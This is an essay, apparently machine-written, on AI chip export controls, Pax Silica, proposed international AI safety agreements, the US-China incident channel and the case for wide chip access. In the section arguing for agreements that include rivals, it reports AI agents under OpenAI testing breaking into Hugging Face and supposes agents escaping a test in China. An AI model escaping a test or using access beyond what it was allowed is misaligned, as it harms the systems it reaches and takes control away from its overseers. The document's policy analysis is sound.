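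This is probably the best working model of the shared approach. No member can veto it, a government knows what it must do to qualify, and its exporters and importers benefit as soon as it qualifies. It provides a common list and something close to mutual recognition, but not shared data, customer checks, joint enforcement or compensation. It also depended on Dutch and Japanese governments that had already bargained hard over chipmaking equipment.

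AI chips do not qualify, perhaps for a practical reason. The Netherlands can match an American control on machines because a Dutch company sells them, but Malaysia has no AI-chip designer to restrict. Malaysia would instead have to control the resale and rental of imported chips, which requires a different kind of law. Four months later, the United States set worldwide terms for AI chips by itself.

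### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's January 2025 framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three groups, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* and other commentaries call tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Terms for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the Netherlands | No cap, provided that the buyer certifies certain conditions |
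| 2 | Everyone else, including Poland, Israel, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | Small orders without a licence, larger ones up to a national cap |
| 3 | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial |

BIS gave two tests for the 18 partners. Their governments had to have measures against diversion, and their companies had to work in an environment that would encourage them to use AI for common security interests. A buyer in one of these countries still had to promise, among other things, not to rent a company from outside the group enough computing power to train a frontier model. A shared system needs this kind of customer check, though BIS set the terms of this one.

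In the middle tier, a buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s without a licence. Larger orders counted against a national cap for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million TPP, a measure of computing power. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Harithas (2025) converts the cap to 49,901 H100s, which he estimates would cost roughly $1.25 billion, or to about 22,000 of the more powerful B200s. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that the agency would presume approval until a country reached its cap and refuse applications after that.

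A government could double its cap to about 100,000 chips by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, technology security and clean-energy policy with those of the United States, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A company could also apply for trusted status under strict security requirements and buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, outside the national cap. Harithas points out that such companies would have faced close questions about their dependence on Chinese suppliers. Many had installed Chinese networking equipment because it was cheap, and the rule provided no money to replace it.

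Cloud companies from the United States and its close partners could get a single authorisation to build almost anywhere. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in tier 1 countries and put no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep half of their controlled chips in the United States.

BIS defended the worldwide licence by arguing that buyers would use the least controlled route. It cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in a range of countries where no licence was needed. If BIS had added only those countries, the buyers could have moved to others. BIS also wanted the largest training clusters to be in places with a low risk of theft or diversion. According to Harithas, the caps were also meant to limit the surplus of chips that might reach China, since no agency can inspect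 every data centre.

The rule therefore tried to make every route harder to use at once, without waiting for other governments to agree, and many of them resented it. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier, although goods move freely among all 27. The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland and the Baltic states, which had strongly supported American security policy, were in the same group as Yemen. Harithas thinks BIS was looking for governments whose re-export controls and enforcement resembled its own, so a loyal ally could still be left out of the first tier.

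Defenders of the rule replied that most AI data centres were already in tier 1, and that few countries in the middle tier were serious contenders at the frontier. Harithas accepts much of this description but thinks it misses how governments would react. He argues that forbidding a country to try to build a frontier model is different from telling it that it probably won't build one. He feared that middle-tier countries, rather than openly revolt, would gradually build a good-enough supply of AI technology among themselves or turn to open-weight models, which the rule's control on model weights exempted and which Chinese companies were publishing. His forecast is plausible, but nobody can test it, because BIS dropped the rule before most of its requirements took effect.

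Allied protests were only one of the pressures behind that decision. Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from industry, and a new administration took office a week after the rule appeared.

The episode supports a second objection to this approach, which is that a design written by one member is not shared. The White House said the rule followed ten months of engagement with foreign partners and others, but the governments that BIS consulted had no vote on their tier or cap. Someone has to write the first draft, and CoCom also began under heavy American pressure. In 1951 Congress passed a law that threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's members could still refuse a proposal.

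The lack of a say also made the rule fragile. Under the 2024 exception, Japan's controls are part of Japanese law and remain so whatever BIS decides. The tiers and caps existed only in American regulations, so the United States ended them with one announcement. If a middle-tier government had passed new export controls to earn the doubled cap, it would have lost that reward but still had the controls.

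### Pax Silica

The Trump administration has its own coalition, Pax Silica, which Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched in Washington on 12 December 2025. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists representatives of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia at the launch, with guests from Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD. Not all of them signed the founding declaration that day, and the Emirates signed later.

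The group has grown quickly. India joined early in 2026, and ten more countries signed in a single week in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* counts 24 signatories and says the declaration does not seem to bind them as a treaty would. Taiwan has not signed but takes part, and it endorsed the declaration in a joint statement with the United States.

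Members seem to have joined for different reasons. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a debate in India, where some commentators saw a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, while the State Department had always presented the group as more about AI than chips. According to Mondaq, the main goal is a secure supply of minerals and semiconductors, with less dependence on a few countries such as China. A government can share that goal without wanting to restrict sales to Chinese customers.

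The group's projects fit that reading. The Philippines plans an industrial hub north of Manila. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that Helberg plans a "Pax Pass" for partners that ship valuable AI products through Panama. In June, nearly three dozen states signed a separate declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

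Controls became more central with the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed it. They agreed on a definition of sensitive technology that includes goods, software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. They called protecting such technology "a shared endeavor" and reaffirmed cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies".

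The declaration's word "respective" leaves each country with its own rules. The declaration names no chip, sets no performance threshold, and doesn't provide for recognising licences or exchanging data on buyers. It does promise working groups, and two of the five proposed topics (supply-chain security hubs, and SI security and resilience) could lead to common checks. The group is less than a year old and might still adopt them.

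Membership is harder to fix. The Netherlands and Taiwan, two indispensable suppliers, did not sign in San Francisco. Of the South-East Asian states, only Singapore and the Philippines had joined Pax Silica by September 2026. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which BIS now lists as diversion risks, had not joined.

Singapore signed the declaration, but the November rule that BIS filed the next day treats it, too, as a diversion risk. The 2024 exception lists the controls a government must adopt and the items for which it will then be exempt. The November rule does not give Singapore terms this specific.

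## The case for an agreement that includes rivals

Pax Silica and the exception of 2024 both leave out China, whose developers come closest to matching American ones. Supporters of an agreement among rivals think China is the one country that any arrangement must include. Allied controls may raise the price of computing power for a developer in Hangzhou, but only the Chinese government can make that developer test a model before release, report an accident or stop a training run.

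The argument starts from the fact that American safety rules, however strict, protect Americans only from models developed under those rules. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Both companies are American, but the attack didn't depend on that. Agents that escaped from a test in China could reach an American server over the same internet. A model that helps a terrorist make a virus is also equally dangerous wherever its developer is based.

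Leaving China out may also speed up its AI development. Denying it chips may strengthen its push to make its own, although that push began long before export controls, and a developer that is behind has a reason to skip tests that would delay it by weeks. The evidence for either effect is thin. The pressure on American developers is easier to document because they describe it themselves. Several of their senior staff wrote in July 2026 that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI development.

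### Reports, tests and limits

Proposals for an agreement differ mainly in how much a government would have to give up. The least demanding is an exchange of incident reports, in which each side tells the other when a model escapes control or somebody uses it in a serious attack. The Soviet Union and the United States made a similar commitment during the Cold War, when both signed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. Reporting still carries a risk, because a rival can learn from an honest account of how an agent got out what the agent can do and which defence failed.

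Common standards and testing would require governments to agree on what a developer must test for and who may see the results, and to enforce this at home. Ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, already compare methods in a network of AI institutes set up in November 2024. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* does not list China among them. Joint testing with a rival is awkward because sharing a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon would reveal knowledge about the weapon. Tests for loss of control would probably be easier to share.

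Binding limits on training are the most demanding. A state would promise that nobody on its territory trains a model above a certain size, either at all or without meeting certain conditions. It would give up capability it could otherwise have had, and would want proof that the others were doing the same.

### What the leading proposals would bind

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, does not directly ask for any of these. Its signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). They asked Washington to back international work on technical and regulatory tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). The request commits neither the companies nor the government to using such tools, but it is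 still notable that competitors jointly asked for the means to slow themselves down.

Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. According to the Indian news agency ANI, the essay set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. A second essay in November proposed principles for legislation, including audits and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

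Amodei also supports tighter export controls on chips. The two positions are compatible if a country needs a comfortable lead over its rivals before it can slow down to work on safety. Beijing may see the same plan as an offer to freeze the race while China is behind.

An earlier campaign wanted governments to begin with prohibitions. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures called for an international agreement on "red lines" by the end of 2026 (MLex, *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*, 2025). They wanted a list of forbidden uses or behaviours, checks that auditors could rely on, and independent oversight by a dedicated body. Gizmodo noted that they gave only examples of red lines and left the actual list to governments. According to its page, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the campaign now has more than 300 prominent supporters, but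 in early December 2026 there was no sign of such an agreement.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, published a far stricter draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and supervise those above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be monitored and kept in a declared facility. The draft would also forbid some research, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same number of operations.

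The cap is low by present standards. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 took 38 times the compute MIRI would allow, and training DeepSeek-V3 took three or four times the cap. Under the assumptions used earlier, the 758 H100s that roughly mark the American licensing threshold would reach the cap in 39 days. Sixteen H100s would need about five years, which is why MIRI sets the monitoring threshold there, since clusters too small to be declared could not break the cap quickly. But a government would have to find and monitor a great many clusters that fit in a single server rack.

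In a 2023 paper on the governance of civilian AI, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a way to give countries a reason to adopt such rules. An international organisation would certify whole countries, checking whether each one's regulator enforces agreed standards. Members would refuse AI products from uncertified countries and could also refuse to sell them chips. Export controls would then penalise countries for staying out, and any country, including China, could end the penalty by meeting the standards. At present, no change in China's safety rules would allow Chinese companies to buy H100 chips.

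### An agency like the IAEA

Many proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The agency publishes safety standards, helps countries use nuclear technology, and sends inspectors to confirm that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It can't force a country to comply, but it reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

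The comparison is encouraging in one respect, since the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the agency at the height of the Cold War. But the process was slow. Washington first proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, the agency opened in 1957, and the treaty that obliges most countries to accept its inspections came into force in 1970.

A more serious difference is whom the inspectors visit. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and exempts them from compulsory inspection, so the system mainly restrains countries that have no bomb. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, which have the most to hide and are the least used to being inspected. It would also have to deal with copying, since a stolen model, unlike a tonne of uranium, can be in many places at once.

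### What governments have signed

Six texts show the progress states have made since Britain held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and none of them is legally binding.

| Date | Text | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
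| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 | No | Yes |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | More than 80 | Yes | Yes |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | 6 countries and 10 companies | No | No |

The United States and China have both signed two international declarations on AI, neither of which required much of them. At Bletchley they recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that countries should work together to address it. The New Delhi declaration was largely about spreading AI's benefits. Companies made firmer commitments in Seoul, where 16 developers, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not contain. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity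 for Progress on Global AI Governance*, describe how governments then shifted their focus from safety to growth, adoption and competition. They suggest that the speed of AI progress may have caused this shift, because countries began to compete over who could profit from it.

The United Nations has bodies that include everyone but only advise. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Even so, a panel with members from both camps could give them an agreed account of the risks, which each side might trust more than the other's intelligence reports. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier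 AI models* (2026) mentions a brief on loss of human control that the panel published in September.

On the same day, 21 September, Finland and Norway launched the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission. Some news reports gave the total as 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

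The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds. They named no threshold and did not ask for a slowdown. According to enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek retelling of a Politico interview, Finnish president Alexander Stubb said he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN.

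AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, objected that a world agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could hold developers liable now, under existing laws. The group is right that negotiation is slow, and governments can enforce those laws while negotiating. But EU or US liability law gives those governments no power over a Chinese developer that sells nothing in their markets.

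The *Paris Call* of 9 November has the support of fewer governments and more companies. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed with 10 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the text lacks enforcement power. Without a timetable or penalties, it seems hard to show that a signatory has broken its commitments.

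### Britain and the G20

Britain plans to seek an agreement through the G20, the group of major economies that includes both the United States and China, when it takes over the presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reports. His model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups drew up principles that each country then put into its own law. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reports that he recalled this approach in the speech.

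On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, after the city where the leaders are to meet on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails":

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
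- AI serves the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

These amount to incident reports and common testing, with no limit on training. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. A letter from the institute prompted the announcement, and Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes him quoting the institute's view that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this is accelerating development. The institute is "highly uncertain" but believes that capabilities could outrun the ability to control them. HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* reports that Burnham conceded the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act.

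The British government is putting international agreement ahead of a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order of priorities makes sense if a law in one medium-sized market would change little. But if Washington or Beijing refuses, Britain could end up with neither an agreement nor a law.

The G20 includes Russia and works by consensus, much like the Wassenaar Arrangement. British officials therefore also talk of a "coalition of the willing" that could go ahead without the holdouts. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* retells a Politico report in which one person close to the talks says success would be a huge victory for middle powers, though Burnham would need American and Chinese approval to achieve it. Politico also expects him to avoid any big move in Miami and start private talks instead.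 If only the willing join, the compact will resemble the Finnish and Norwegian call with Britain added, and it will still lack the two largest developers, the United States and China.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The most direct attempt to include a rival began when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. On the 25th the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes both passages from the American fact sheet.

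China's statement came a day later, and the two governments disagreed about the name. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". Reuters reported that Beijing instead wrote "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. The difference matters little for a conversation but would matter in a treaty, because US documents use "super intelligence" for AI of any ability, while many researchers reserve the word for machines far beyond human ability. A duty to report "SI incidents" could therefore cover nearly everything or nothing that exists today.

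More basic things are also undecided. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, President Trump told reporters as Xi left that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not open its technology up to a country it was leading by at least a year. These remarks leave room for exchanging warnings but hardly any for limits on training.

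The presidents met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two men had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

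If Bessent is right, this extends the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the evidence is an interview with one participant, and Xinhua's summary of Xi's words is much vaguer. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China promised more cooperation on AI, but that there was no major breakthrough. None of these accounts gives an opening date for the incident channel. The next meeting should be at the G20 in Miami.

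The American rule on remote access took effect on the day the two men met. China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to it, and the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. Bessent said the limits on chip sales would stay. The talks went ahead anyway, which counts against the claim that export controls make cooperation on safety impossible. But the talks produced very little, and nobody outside the two governments can tell how much of that was due to the dispute over chips.

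### If a rival signs and cheats

Sceptics say China would sign an agreement, keep training AI models in secret and overtake the countries that obeyed. The Soviet Union did roughly this with biological weapons. It signed the convention banning them in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret programme, which the convention's members had no right to inspect.

How much cheating matters depends on what the agreement requires. If Beijing hides an incident, Washington knows as little as it would have without a reporting channel. If Chinese developers fake a safety test, American developers have still paid to do their own tests properly, but their models are safer as a result. Cheating puts the honest side behind only when the agreement limits training. The fear of cheating is therefore a poor reason to refuse the modest agreements now under discussion, though a state still has to be careful about what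 its own reports reveal.

For training limits, supporters reply that checks need only make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a government gains G from cheating that nobody discovers. If the others find out, it loses L, because they resume their own training and perhaps impose sanctions. If they find out with probability p, cheating pays on average only when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

So p has to be at least G / (G + L) to deter it. If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50% chance of discovery is enough. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to be 90%, and at 99 times it has to be 99%.

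People who expect AI to improve gradually put G fairly low, since a few months of secret training would give a country an edge that others could make up. People who expect an AI system that can rapidly build better ones think the first country to get there might dominate the rest for good, so they have to put G so high that hardly any inspection would be reliable enough. They also tend to be the most worried about loss of control, and if they are right, a cheater would be risking its own survival as well. A government would then have much less to gain by cheating, but this would deter it only if it believed the danger was real.

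How soon inspectors find a secret training run matters as much as how likely they are to find it, because a cheater caught after the run has finished already has the model. A lead gives the honest side some protection. If the United States really is a year ahead, as Trump says, a Chinese developer using a few hidden clusters would first have to make up that year, and each month would give inspectors another chance to find it. China would not have this protection if the Americans cheated.

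China has its own reasons to distrust the United States. The short life of the AI Diffusion Rule showed how quickly American policy can change, and a promise by one president may not bind the next. Fear of being cheated can stop both governments from signing an agreement even if each would keep its word, but Cold War arms control suggests that they can reach one without trusting each other. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles, and each could count the other's silos from space. A comparable agreement on AI would need some way for each side to detect the other's large training runs, whether through inspectors or through the chips themselves.

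## The case for wide access instead of denial

Even an agreement that included China would have to deny some access, at least for training runs above the limit. Supporters of the fourth view think denial is a mistake. American chip sellers and the Trump administration want foreigners to buy American technology, and governments that import their AI want a supply that nobody can cut off. China and many developing countries say that access is a matter of development and that export controls are a form of discrimination. These groups agree that denial does harm, but they disagree about whose technology the world should use.

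### Selling to keep the world on American technology

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, made the commercial argument for years. Programmers write software for Nvidia's chips on its CUDA platform. Their tools make the chips more useful to later buyers, and moving the work to another maker's chips is slow and expensive. By Huang's count, about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they could not buy from Nvidia, he argued, they would write for Huawei. Huawei would then have a huge home market without American competition, and could use the profits to build better chips and sell them abroad.

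The administration extended this argument from chips to whole systems. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, servers, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Packages the government selects can receive federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. They must still comply with export controls, so the program does not by itself widen Chinese buyers' access.

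Trump went further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. According to Fortune (2025), he said the sales would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, but he excluded the more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips. In *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, Albergotti (2025) describes the decision as an attempt to find a middle ground that would keep American technology the world standard. When BIS wrote the decision into its rules in January, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

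The sales came with conditions. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that an applicant had to show that the exports would not reduce the chip production available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory had tested the product. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) adds that exports could not exceed half of what the company sold at home.

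The government collects its 25% share as a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips enter the United States, incur the tariff and then go on to China. The detour probably exists because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. That would also explain why the softer licensing policy covers only chips shipped from the United States.

Some opponents, including Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed that the contest would turn on whose technology the world adopts. But Warner called the administration's approach haphazard and transactional (*Warner's Statement on Trump's Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China*, 2025). The House Select Committee on China (2025) argued that older chips are not safe to sell, because progress in AI depends on total computing power and a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. Six weeks after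 the announcement, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for such chips, according to Roll Call (2026).

### What Washington approved and what China took

On 19 November 2026 the same committee published BIS's licensing records. The Export Control Reform Act allows this when secrecy would harm the national interest. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved 879,868. The approved chips were Nvidia H200s and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X.

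Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists individual licences, and Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* compares some of them with what the buyers had asked for.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Outcome of the request, where known |
|---|---:|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Granted in full |
| ByteDance | about 150,000 | |
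| DiDi, a ride-hailing company | 99,780 | |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | About 950,000 sought |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Granted in full |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | Granted in full |
| All buyers | 879,868 | 3.4 million sought |

Many of the licences are for 75,000 chips from one supplier to one buyer, which looks like a ceiling. Even so, in six months BIS approved nearly 18 times as many chips for China as the 2025 framework's three-year cap for a middle-tier country such as Poland.

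Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, saw the approval of only about one in four requested chips as evidence of restraint, but the approval rate is a poor measure of how strict the review was. Companies that expect a ceiling may ask for more than they need, and Alibaba's request alone makes up more than a quarter of the total.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips went to companies the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD do account for 31% of the approvals, but Business Today points out that only Tencent, which accounts for 17%, had been on the list since January 2025. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, withdrew the listing, and restored it in June, after BIS had approved the licences.

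Two other findings are harder to dismiss. Every application listed the risk of diversion as "low", and Nvidia's applications named the firms Maginfra and New Matrix, which committee chairman Brian Mast called suspected smuggling fronts. Mast did not establish that BIS had approved sales to them.

Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China lagged far behind at first. In February an American export enforcement official said Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July Kessler told Congress that "very few" had shipped, the South China Morning Post reported. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*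 (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

China was holding up much of the trade. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. CNA's prices imply that an eight-chip server cost around $300,000 a year earlier, or less than $40,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 to 96,000 chips, and Nvidia sold fewer in the previous quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong stock as sales, or the estimate is too high.

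CNA also cites a report in The Information, a technology publication, that Beijing might let in fewer than 200,000 H200s for training models and wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference, which means running the models. That would give China foreign chips where its own are weakest and keep the rest of the market for Huawei and other Chinese makers. Nvidia argued that selling to China would deny Chinese makers a protected market, but the Chinese government can protect that market itself, even if Washington allows the sales.

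Raising revenue is also a weak reason to sell to China while chips are scarce. H200 sales there brought in about 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in its best quarter. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule on remote access could cut that revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. But Kress said waiting orders would make up for any loss, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If other customers will buy every available chip, selling to China mainly changes who has the computing power. The revenue argument could become stronger if demand falls or factories catch up.

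### Countries that buy their AI abroad

Governments such as Canada's and France's see wide access as a solution to their dependence on American technology. In June 2026 a US order led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models from all customers, and European and Canadian politicians have cited the episode since. ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". He drew the lesson that Canada had to "build out and diversify".

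Mistral, the French developer, has the most direct commercial interest in this view. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compares AI to electricity a century ago, when a country that built no power stations had to depend on buying power from its neighbours. He wants customers to be able to run models on machines they control. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar pitch at the G7 summit in June, proposing partnerships that would guarantee countries and companies ownership of their models, data and local computing power. Cohere had already bought Aleph Alpha, a German developer.

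Governments have announced far more than they have built. In February 2025 the European Commission presented a €20 billion plan, publicly and privately funded, for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries but had not chosen a site by the end of that year. Europe does have JUPITER, a supercomputer that opened in Jülich, Germany, in September 2025. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and mainly serves scientists. Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to put 13,800 Nvidia chips in a data centre near Paris.

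Canada set aside C$2 billion for domestic computing power in 2024. One of its first awards, of up to C$240 million, went to Cohere, which planned to use a Canadian data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company. India approved a five-year scheme worth about $1.25 billion in 2024. It pays part of the rent on privately owned chips, and by late 2025 it offered about 38,000 of them for less than a dollar an hour each. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, used subsidised chips to train models that it published in February 2026.

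These amounts of computing power are useful but small by the standards of the leading developers. India's national scheme had fewer than half as many chips as BIS approved for DiDi, and a European gigafactory would have about as many as DiDi.

Nearly all of the chips are also American designs, so a government that builds such a data centre is still dependent, though less urgently. A developer can shut off access to a model within hours, while an installed chip keeps working for years after its maker stops selling. Domestic computing power therefore gives a country time to find another supplier. A developer trying to stay at the frontier doesn't get that time, because it needs new chips every year or two.

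Nvidia can accept this version because it sells the chips either way, and Huang urged governments to own "sovereign AI". The American export programme fits it less well, because Washington wants foreigners to adopt the whole package, including the models and cloud services that these governments are trying to replace.

### Access as a matter of development

China argued for wide access to AI before the H200 dispute. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI, and the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the government released the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which asks countries to build computing infrastructure, share open-source technology and help the Global South to use AI. The premier, Li Qiang, warned there that AI could become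 an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

The action plan sets no sums, deadlines or duties for any named country. The proposal for the organisation named a likely headquarters but no budget, voting rule or power over members. An earlier Chinese plan on AI training for developing countries, from September 2024, was more specific, with China promising to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025.

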